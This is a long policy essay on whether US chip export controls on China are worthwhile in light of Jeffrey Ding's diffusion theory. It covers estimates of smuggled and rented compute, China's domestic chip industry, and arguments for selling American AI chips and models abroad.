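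The economic effect of a lag in months depends on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose that in the earlier example the value of full adoption rises by two percentage points a year until it reaches 20 percent in year 10. If B's models are nine months behind, full adoption is worth 18.5 percent to B, so B gains 8.3 percent and stays comfortably ahead. B's models would have to be more than three years behind for A to catch up.

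But the value of full adoption might double every year, perhaps because AI is helping to build better AI. In that case, the same nine-month lag leaves B with technology worth 11.9 percent, and B gains only 5.4 percent. With that lag, A comes out ahead if the value doubles in less than about 15 months. People who agree on how far behind China is can therefore disagree about whether the lag matters if they expect AI's value to grow at different rates.

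The lag also depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with fewer chips. RAND's paper on DeepSeek estimates that, over 12 years, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a sixth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's present performance after about 21 months. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to the H200 licences, would double the American lead in computing power in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. On this rough calculation, that doubling would add about eight months to the lag.

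The calculation probably overstates the lag, since Chinese models are much less than 21 months behind. National totals don't measure how much computing power a single laboratory has, and developers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a better one. The essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, republished by Kritik Bakis, makes the choice of strategy depend on how easy it is to catch up. If it is easy, the contest is mostly about getting American systems into use abroad, but if rivals cannot easily reproduce the hardware and expertise behind a model, defending the lead deserves more of the effort.

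### What a delay is worth

Ding's historical cases mostly compare countries that adopted a technology well with countries that adopted it badly. They provide much less evidence about what happens when one country tries to deny a technology to another. Britain tried to do this by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but its rivals still industrialised. This supports Ding's view that such monopolies do not last. To judge whether the restrictions were worthwhile, however, we would need to know how much earlier those rivals would have industrialised without them.

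More recent attempts to deny rivals a technology worked for a few years. The Asia Society notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four. In 2019 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology, including chips, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone that probably contained an advanced chip made in China. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* treats China's response as proof that controls will not stop it from innovating in the long term. That seems right, but the controls could still have delayed Huawei by several years.

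The example shows what a few years might be worth. If controls only delay B's start, and B then adopts at its full 5 points a year, each year of delay means that B passes A 2.5 years later. A four-year delay moves that point from year 2.5 to year 12.5. The policy fails as an attempt at monopoly, because B still gets the technology and overtakes A, but it keeps A ahead for ten years longer.

How A uses those years matters as much as how many it gets. If A does nothing with them, the controls only delay its defeat. If it raises its own pace to 5 points, B cannot pass it before every firm in A has adopted, so controls and domestic adoption would work best together. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win American AI Leadership* takes roughly this position. It argues that the controls gain time, which the United States should use to build its lead and win markets abroad.

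This applies to AI only up to a point. China has already started adopting AI, so chip controls can no longer delay its start. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. At most, controls could delay the use of later, better models or limit how many people can use the present ones at once.

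### Ten years or twenty

Ding's most careful argument against the controls depends on timing. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 reply to the Anthropic paper in his ChinAI newsletter, he argues that the controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead companies to rearrange their supply chains so that future controls cannot reach them. If AI takes at least a decade to affect national power, these drawbacks grow and the benefits shrink. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* likewise calls the debate over timing fundamental, and contrasts a world in which transformative AI arrives within two or three years with one in which it takes a decade or more.

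This version of the argument is much stronger than the claim that controls cannot work, because it allows that they may work for a while. In the example, suppose that controls limit the growth in the share of B's firms using AI to 3 points a year for the first five years, and that B responds by building a chip industry that raises this to 6 points a year. In year 10, 39 percent of B's firms use AI, compared with 45 percent if A had never imposed controls. The two paths meet at 75 percent in year 16, and after that B is better off than it would have been without controls. On these figures, someone should favour the controls if they care about the next ten years, but not if they care about the next twenty.

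The figure of 6 points assumes that the controls caused B to build the industry, which is only partly true of China. FDD (2025) notes that Beijing has put billions of dollars into a national chip fund since 2014, years before the main American controls. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls spurred this effort on, while also limiting China's ability to make the most advanced chips in the near term. A few weeks after Washington relaxed its policy on the H200, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observed that the sales did not appear to be altering China's push for its own chips, though that is a short test. If Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does, the controls add less to the loss than Ding's argument needs, and lifting them now would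 recover little of it.

Ding also has an objection that applies only if the controls succeed. He told The New Bazaar that closing all the loopholes might hinder China's economic growth, and that a weak China could be more dangerous than a strong and stable one. He takes this idea from the political scientist Michael Beckley, who argues that rising powers become more aggressive when their growth slows. Ding adds in his newsletter that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety. Both are serious reasons for caution, and neither depends on the diffusion theory. The worry about a weak China is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls cannot work, because the more chips get through, the less the controls can slow China's growth.

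## Do chip controls slow China's use of AI, or only its frontier research?

Chip controls probably slow both China's use of AI and its frontier research, because companies need chips to run AI models as well as to train them. The evidence that they slow research is stronger. Several leading Chinese developers are known to be short of computing power, while nobody seems to have measured how many ordinary businesses go without AI because of a shortage. If the controls do slow adoption, Jeffrey Ding's theory counts in their favour.

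### Why using AI takes so many chips

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips do roughly two calculations for every parameter (a number learned in training) that the model uses. A developer pays to train each model once but pays for inference, which means running the trained model, on every request.

The number of tasks an AI chip can do in a day depends heavily on the kind of task. For a rough estimate, suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters per token, so each token takes 80 billion calculations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 2,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second. If it runs at a fifth of that speed in practice, it handles about 5,000 tokens a second, or 430 million a day. That is enough for 430,000 short chatbot exchanges, if each takes 1,000 tokens. An AI agent that repairs a company's software might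 read and write 2 million tokens per job, so the same chip could do only about 216 such jobs a day.

At that rate, a million H100s could give everyone in China about 300 chatbot exchanges a day, but the same chips could complete less than one agent job a day for every three Chinese workers. A chip shortage that chatbot users never notice can therefore become serious once companies start giving long tasks to agents. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*), so the controls have clearly not kept people in China from using simple AI.

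RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect an ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A large company can gather enough chips for one important run, but an economy cannot set chips aside for every business that wants them. If this is right, the controls limit individual frontier models less than their supporters hope, and limit widespread use more than Ding assumes.

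### Getting by with fewer chips, or older ones

Developers can reduce the need for chips by making models cheaper to run. Rhodium Group reported at the time that DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used several new techniques that lowered the cost of training and inference. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that because open models need less computing power, Chinese manufacturers can use AI in their factories and collect the resulting data without the most advanced hardware. Washington could then limit the training of frontier models and still fail to stop China from building an advantage in industrial AI.

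Many industrial uses of AI need little computing power. For example, a camera that checks parts on a production line can run a small model on a cheap chip. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners. It rates China dominant in connected devices, and the G7 group dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing, and digital applications and services. China is therefore strong where AI needs the fewest scarce chips. It is weaker in services, where agents are likely to need many more chips and where Ding thinks Japan fell behind in the 1980s.

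Models that need less computing power don't necessarily end a chip shortage either. If each job needs half as much computing power and companies respond by running three times as many jobs, they need 50 percent more chips.

Older chips could help, but some of them are idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reported in July that growing use of models and agents was causing shortages of advanced computing capacity in China, while some lower- and mid-tier capacity went unused. Liang attributes the idle capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. Chinese engineers could fix much of this without any change in American policy, but Ding would expect a country with a diffusion deficit to handle such practical problems badly. When a business cannot get computing power, the cause may be American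 controls, poor diffusion at home, or both, and the shortage alone is not enough to tell which.

### How short of chips are Chinese companies?

The clearest recent evidence comes from developers. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (Jeong, 2026), a South Korean news report on China's reliance on Nvidia, cites Reuters on difficulties at Zhipu, which had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing power overseas, because Chinese chips alone cannot meet its needs. Moonshot made this forecast before the new limits on renting had taken full effect.

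High prices also point to a shortage, and they are stronger evidence than complaints because buyers are spending their own money. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that racks of Nvidia's B300 chips were selling for $2.8 million on the black market, and that Nvidia was requiring cloud partners to keep 51 percent of their capacity for customers from outside China. Washington announced its own limits on renting a week later.

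The controls are not the only constraint on Chinese AI developers. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that these developers were short of capital as well as computing power. Advanced chips were also scarce outside China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that Nvidia expected a $500 billion order backlog for its two newest generations of chips. Without the controls, Chinese companies would therefore get more chips than they do now, but probably still fewer than they wanted. Ahmed attributes the nine-month lag he warned of in Chinese models to a crackdown on distillation as well as to the controls.

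A developer with too few chips has to choose between training its next model and serving its current customers. Moonshot's forecast suggests that a developer would cut at least some research first. Chan sees a similar choice at the national level. He says Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate on efficient models, adoption and AI in the physical world, partly because computing power and capital are limited and partly because these are Beijing's priorities. So the controls may have pushed China towards adoption while also making it more expensive. Anyone who supports the controls because of the diffusion theory has to show that the added expense hinders adoption more than the push helps it.

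### Smuggled and rented chips

Chip controls can limit Chinese companies only to the extent that they keep chips from reaching them. No one publishes a full count of the chips these companies use, so researchers have to estimate it from partial data. They usually count in H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by how many low-precision calculations they can do per second. It ignores memory and networking, so it tends to overstate the performance of chips that are weak in either.

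Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips that had left legal supply chains according to indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of that total. Epoch discounted the figures because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then allowed for undiscovered smuggling. Its best guess was that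 authorities and journalists find about a quarter of smuggled chips, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This method gave a middle estimate of 530,000.

The second approach started from the black market inside China. Following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it arrived at about 700,000 chips. The two approaches gave similar results, which is mildly reassuring, but both depend heavily on press reports. The share of smuggling that goes undetected matters most, and the evidence does little to narrow the range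 of estimates for it.

Customs records provide a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Nanos and colleagues' figure of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips implies a higher total. It would be about a million H100s if each chip and its supporting equipment uses 1.4 kilowatts, and more in H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer. But they were writing almost a year after Epoch's count ends.

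Renting is even harder to measure, because the chips never enter China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Such training grew steadily after Washington restricted H20 sales in April 2025, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), Cassia King estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly all the cloud compute that American laboratories don't rent, and King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure.

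The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies get about 24 percent of their AI computing power by renting abroad and 22 percent from smuggled chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) also puts the combined share at almost half. Jeong reports that the institute expected a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. China depends on Nvidia more than these shares suggest, because Chinese companies also bought Nvidia chips legally, including H20s that Epoch AI counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

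ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total computing power at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented chips. The next day, a ChinaTalk colleague estimated how much computing power China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. The colleague already knew the first answer and says the second estimate involves much more guesswork, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the total than it looks.

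Before Washington restricted renting in November, the Institute for Progress expected China's total computing power to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Rented computing power would have grown from 1 million in 2026 to 2.8 million, supplying more than two-fifths of the total increase. If the new rule freezes renting at its 2026 level and nothing else changes, China will have 7 million, a fifth less than expected. If the rule ends renting altogether, China will have 6 million, about a third less than expected but still 30 percent more than in 2026.

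Losing access to chips rented abroad would first slow frontier research, since the largest known renters used them for training. But a company that can no longer train abroad may train in China instead, on chips that were serving customers. A rule that officials aimed mainly at frontier models could then affect ordinary users too.

### How large could the gap become?

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the computing power available to Chinese companies, including smuggled and rented chips. In its December 2026 scenarios, it compares strict enforcement, with no smuggling, unregulated renting or H200 sales, with a transactional policy that lets Chinese companies rent from the large American cloud providers.

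| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

China's own chip production explains most of the range under strict enforcement, because Chinese companies would have little else to use. Assuming the same American stock, strict enforcement leaves China with about 70 percent less computing power in 2030 than the transactional policy does if Chinese chip output grows slowly, and 40 percent less if it grows quickly. Strict enforcement also requires export control officers abroad. The United States had eight in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, according to Jeong, and the plan to reach 65 a year later depends on Congress.

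Other estimates are much larger, mainly because they count different chips. An earlier IFP analysis estimated a US advantage of 21 to 49 times, but it counted only chips produced in 2026 and assumed no exports to China and no smuggling. Rhodium counts the chips that companies already have, however they got them.

China's AI chip output will probably grow slowly over the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. After that, memory should become less scarce, but Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

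China has the money and electricity to run more AI chips than it has. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would run mostly on domestic chips. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. The American lead in AI computing power is much larger, which suggests that chips are scarcer in China than places to put them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is an example. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated from satellite images and public documents that the site could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware, but found that it had only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

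These ratios are more useful for judging China's frontier research than its adoption of AI, because a lab competing to build the best model needs to know how much computing power its rivals have, while a hospital in Chengdu only needs enough for its own work. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that, under assumptions that CFR considers very generous, Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027. Its output would still fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power to 2 percent, because Nvidia would grow faster. China would then fall further behind in the race for the best model, even though Chinese businesses would get at least five times as many new Huawei chips a year.

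China's computing power could also grow in Rhodium's worst case for China, in which the American lead widens from 12 times in 2027 to 17 times in 2030. If American computing power triples over those three years, China's more than doubles. Whether this is enough for Chinese businesses depends on demand, which CFR describes as growing exponentially. The controls can slow adoption only to the extent that demand exceeds supply. Liang's report suggests that demand for advanced capacity already exceeds supply.

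### Have the controls sped up Chinese substitutes?

Ding argues that chip controls encourage China to develop its own chips. The best evidence for this seems to be the market share of domestic suppliers, which reportedly rose from less than 10 percent of China's AI chip market before 2022 to close to half now. DeepSeek has also moved towards Huawei's chips. This is a real change, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers trained more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.

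But domestic suppliers' market share can rise simply because imports fall. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 units of computing power a year, 10 from domestic suppliers. If controls cut imports from 90 units to 20 and domestic suppliers double their output, the domestic share rises to 50 percent, but companies get only 40 units in total. China's actual market has grown, so its position is better than in this example. Still, market share doesn't measure how much of the lost supply Chinese chips have replaced, and figures for ordinary sales leave out smuggled and rented chips.

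Some of the "domestic" chips also contained foreign parts. In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied on a stock of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Without them, Huawei would have produced far fewer chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Its growing sales in those years were therefore partly a sign that foreign dies had got past the controls.

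China's drive for self-reliance also predates the controls. Its 2014 chip fund started with $26.1 billion, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*, and the government wanted China to lead the world in every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030. IFP expects Beijing to keep protecting its chipmakers with procurement rules and limits on foreign chips whatever Washington does. American sales would then add to China's computing power without displacing Chinese chips. Beijing's behaviour since 2025 fits this view. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports. By early March 2026, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s and had reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval.

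The controls may still have had an effect. A government can have a plan for years without pursuing it hard, and private companies had little reason to buy inferior Chinese chips while they could get Nvidia's. Beijing might also have been less eager to limit imports if Washington had never shown that it could cut them off.

The controls also have opposing effects. Limits on selling AI chips to China give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have, while limits on memory and chipmaking equipment make it harder for Huawei to supply them. CFR says the equipment controls have made it hard for SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, to move beyond an older production process. So the chip controls could have sped up China's switch to domestic chips while the equipment controls slowed it, and the two effects cannot be separated using an overall figure for China's progress.

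To tell whether the controls caused Chinese chip suppliers to grow faster, we would need to know how quickly they would have grown without the controls. If they gained ground just as quickly in types of chip that Washington never restricted, Beijing's industrial policy would be the more likely cause. We could also compare what private companies ordered just before and after a sudden change in American rules. The H20 ban of April 2025 and its reversal in July would have been a good test, but Beijing imposed restrictions of its own. Government budgets and procurement rules could help too, if they showed how much support officials had approved before October 2022 and how much they added afterwards.

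Rhodium's scenarios vary the growth of Chinese chip production independently of American policy, whereas Ding thinks that strict controls make rapid growth more likely. If he is completely right, and strict enforcement leads to rapid growth while a transactional policy leads to slow growth, the United States has a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would still have given it a larger lead in 2027, but China would enter the 2030s with a stronger chip industry. If Chinese production would grow slowly under either policy, the American lead in 2030 is 17-fold with strict enforcement and fivefold with a transactional policy.

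## Does the diffusion theory support selling American chips and models abroad?

Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory gives little support to selling American chips and models abroad. It concerns what a country gains when its own firms adopt a new technology. The usual argument for exports is that foreign customers who build on American technology will find it hard to switch to alternatives, and that their spending funds American research. People call both this argument and Ding's theory "diffusion", so they cite him for policies that his theory does not recommend. For China, his theory is closer to an argument against selling.

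### One word, two mechanisms

The argument for selling American chips and models abroad is closer to the leading-sector view that Ding wrote against than to his diffusion theory. In Ding's theory, the main gain from a technology goes to its user. If a hospital in Nairobi starts using an American model to read X-rays, Kenyan medicine becomes more productive, while the American company gets a payment and perhaps a customer who would find it troublesome to switch. Whether many such customers add up to national power depends on market share, so the export argument relies on keeping rivals out of a new industry, as the leading-sector view does.

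Both meanings appear in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper by Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. After dozens of interviews, Winter-Levy (2024) sorted opinion on AI exports into three strategies. Supporters of "control" would keep advanced chips, large data centres and model weights within a small group of close allies. Most of them expect dramatic advances within a few years. They worry that a host government could steal a model, or seize a data centre as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

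Supporters of "diffusion" want American companies to sell widely and quickly, before competitors take the market. They include much of the technology industry and analysts who expect AI to develop gradually. They warn that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries to grow. Supporters of "leverage" would sell in return for concessions, such as better security or a break with Huawei. Negotiating these concessions takes time, and Microsoft complained about its long wait for licences for its partnership with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. The AI Diffusion Framework, released a month after the paper, was an attempt to balance all three aims, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*.

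Winter-Levy cites Ding and Allan Dafoe when discussing the second strategy. Its supporters reason that if a general-purpose technology takes decades to change the balance of power, a short lead at the frontier matters little, so hoarding the technology achieves little. To argue for exports as well as against controls, they add that whoever enters a foreign market first will be hard to dislodge. This second claim does not come from Ding and is in some tension with the first, because a process that takes decades should leave time to win customers later, unless early choices bind the buyer.

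### How dependence is supposed to work

When a foreign company or government buys American chips, rents from an American cloud provider or builds on an American model, its programmers learn the tools and its systems come to rely on them. Leaving then costs more than staying, so the buyer keeps paying, and the supplier spends part of the income on research that keeps its products ahead. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) make this argument about poorer countries in *The Other AI Race*, noting that a country that changes its cloud provider needs new infrastructure, new software and retrained staff. They also want Washington to be able to deny adversaries access when necessary.

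How well American cloud providers can keep their customers abroad depends partly on how quickly a customer would recover the cost of switching. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Chinese providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Suppose a company pays an American provider $1 million a year and would have to spend $600,000 to move. It would recover that cost in three years with a 20 percent discount, or in 18 months with a 40 percent discount. If the Chinese government paid half the cost of the move, those times would halve.

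The cost of moving old systems also ties a buyer to its provider much less in a fast-growing market than in a settled one. If the company doubles its spending on AI every year, seven-eighths of its spending three years from now will go on work it does not do today, and it could give that work to another provider. Many companies would still keep new work where their data already is.

Chips also tie customers to a supplier more than models do. A data centre full of American chips is expensive to replace, and engineers have to adapt code written for Nvidia's chips before it will run on Huawei's. Switching models is easier, since a business can often send the same request to a different one after some testing.

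Using customers as leverage can make them harder to keep. A threat to cut off supply is most effective against buyers who cannot leave, but each threat gives buyers a reason to prepare to leave. *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* (Muhaj and Kennedy, 2026) argues that nobody builds critical systems on a supplier with unstable rules, and that Washington should treat predictability as a strategic asset. Three months later, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic cut off the company's foreign users without warning.

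### Selling to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, was the most prominent advocate of selling to China. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy* quotes him as saying that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI". He thought that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition in China would only make them stronger abroad. He took this case to senators in December 2025, when he was trying to get a provision that would have made sales to China even harder removed from a bill (The National, 2025).

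Huang has also made an argument like Ding's. An article reposted on SemiWiki, written when Washington eased restrictions on H200 sales, says he increasingly argues that leadership in AI will depend on how broadly an economy adopts it. The article contrasts his view with that of Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* and regards computing power as one of the few choke points that the United States still controls.

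But if broad adoption decides who leads, selling chips to China helps China lead. Huang can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that the platform's owner gains more than its users. That is the dependence argument again, and it departs from Ding. If Miller is right, each sale also gives away some of a scarce advantage. A sale could easily supply computing power now and create some dependence for later, so the key question is how long the dependence would last.

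Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen sharply. Huang told the Associated Press that it was about 95 percent before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40 percent in 2025 and expected about 8 percent in 2026, with Huawei at about 50 percent. Washington caused much of the early decline by banning Nvidia's best products, which supports Huang's position.

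But when Washington allowed the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out. It let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August 2026. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. A week later, Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China. On November 17, after Huang had left, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 there.

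Switching costs discourage companies from changing suppliers, but they constrain a government much less, because it can order companies to bear those costs or cover them itself. Chinese developers seem to remain attached to Nvidia. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. So far, this counts against Huang's claim that controls drive developers to other platforms. But Beijing has chosen to build up its own suppliers anyway, which counts equally against the hope of using that attachment as leverage.

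Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has doubts about the controls, argued in *Diffusion Confusion*, a January 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, that more sales would not have delayed the Chinese substitutes. A delay is also unlikely for now because of the chip shortage in China, which presumably lets Huawei sell whatever it makes. Nvidia could take customers from Huawei once Chinese production had caught up with demand, but by then Beijing would need Nvidia even less.

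ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) defends the sales on other grounds, arguing that the H200 would not change much because China already has about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing capacity, including a surplus. Later reports of a shortage of advanced capacity cast doubt on that surplus. And if China does not need these chips, it is unlikely to become dependent on them.

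### Do foreign sales pay for American research?

The other half of the export argument has better evidence. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering*, note that Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. They cite Federal Reserve research which found that chip controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. They add that a large body of economic work shows that firms invest more in research when they can sell to a larger market.

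One objection is that Nvidia can already sell every chip it can get made, so losing China reduces its pricing power somewhat but not its output. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run, but reply that companies plan research years ahead based on how large they expect the market to be. The reply is reasonable, but the effect is hard to see at Nvidia today. On the day it gave up H200 sales to China, the company forecast that its total sales would grow by about 75 percent in fiscal 2028, according to AsiaOne's *'Business as usual': Nvidia's Kress passes first test* (2026). Smaller suppliers, and makers of chipmaking equipment with fewer customers elsewhere, may well suffer more.

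Even if the effect is large, the United States can fund the research without selling to China. Bloomfield and Gordon propose tightening the controls and giving the affected companies tax credits for research, which would also give those companies less reason to lobby against the controls. Moreover, in Ding's terms, money for research adds to innovation capacity, which the United States already has in plenty.

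Sales to China can also take chips away from American adopters. The IFP estimates that each H200 made for export displaces enough production of Nvidia's better B200 chips to provide 1.7 times as much processing performance. At that ratio, the roughly 250,000 new H200s that Nvidia had made by March 2026 displaced B200s with the processing performance of about 425,000 H200s. If the estimate is right, few H200 sales beyond existing stock could meet the January rule's condition about capacity for American customers.

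### Selling to everyone else

The dependence argument is more promising for third countries, because few of them can build their own substitutes. Several groups have proposed that the United States sell these countries the "full stack" of chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications as one package. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) calls this "full-stack diffusion" and proposes supporting it with finance and technical standards while keeping the controls on China. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* treats export promotion as a third pillar of policy, alongside building up the industry at home and keeping its key resources from China.

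Ball's essay warns against restricting such sales. He points out that after Britain failed to keep its textile machinery to itself, Americans also sold their own machines to other countries. The American machines may have been worse at first, but that mattered little when British ones were illegal or hard to buy. In Ball's account, Britain lost the foreign market as well as its exclusive hold on the technology.

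China is not yet in the position of those American machine-makers, at least in chips. It cannot make enough AI chips for itself, so a country that Washington turns away may find that Huawei has few to offer. China competes mainly by offering cheap cloud services, state loans and models. Chinese companies also sell packages of their own. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes an "AI in a box" that Alibaba and Huawei market, which is supposed to combine Huawei chips with Alibaba's cloud services and ready-trained models.

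Good figures on who is winning are scarce. Lu and Winter-Levy's figures date from mid-2025 and measure different things. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 59 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centres, but that includes their huge American sites, so it overstates their position elsewhere. DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, in the weeks after its release, and it later passed 125 million downloads, but downloads don't measure continued use. Neither figure measures what share of Indonesian or Nigerian businesses use American or Chinese AI. Some of these markets are still largely open; in Nigeria, for example, American cloud companies had yet to build a full-scale data centre.

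Chinese open-weight models complicate this question, because a foreign buyer can run them on American chips. An Indonesian bank, for example, could download Alibaba's Qwen model and run it on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. American companies would lose a model customer but keep a cloud and chip customer. Alibaba would earn nothing directly from the download, and nobody in Beijing could switch the model off.

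So these models reduce American market share without necessarily making anyone dependent on China. They also limit what American developers can charge, at least for tasks that don't need a frontier model, and Muhaj and Kennedy think most customers abroad have only such tasks. Lu and Winter-Levy mention language support as another attraction. Alibaba claims its Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, against twelve for a comparable Meta model, though Lu and Winter-Levy are not sure the Chinese models are as good in all those languages as the number suggests. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that censorship hasn't kept Chinese models from competing abroad.

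Lu and Winter-Levy fear that data and revenue from these markets will flow back to Chinese companies and support further progress. This is plausible when a customer rents from a Chinese cloud, but much less so when the customer runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Cloud services and chips are therefore more valuable markets for the United States to hold than models.

Many buyers don't want to depend on American suppliers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, describe how fear of lock-in puts governments off American offers, and give the example of France moving its health data off Microsoft's cloud. Advertising dependence as the strategic benefit of exports gives customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Muhaj and Kennedy would let local telecoms and software companies run part of the system and share the profits. That would make customers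 more willing to stay but leave America with less control.

### The American exports programme

The Trump administration's main attempt to sell the full stack is the American AI Exports Program, since renamed the American SI Exports Program. Companies form consortia, each offering a complete package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had 78 applications by July 2026, which an official said was three times as many as it had expected. Officials also warned that they had too few staff to do the work.

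On November 16, the department chose the first 33 consortia. American commercial diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists the benefits as diplomatic support, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. From November 30, companies could apply for help with a single deal without offering every layer.

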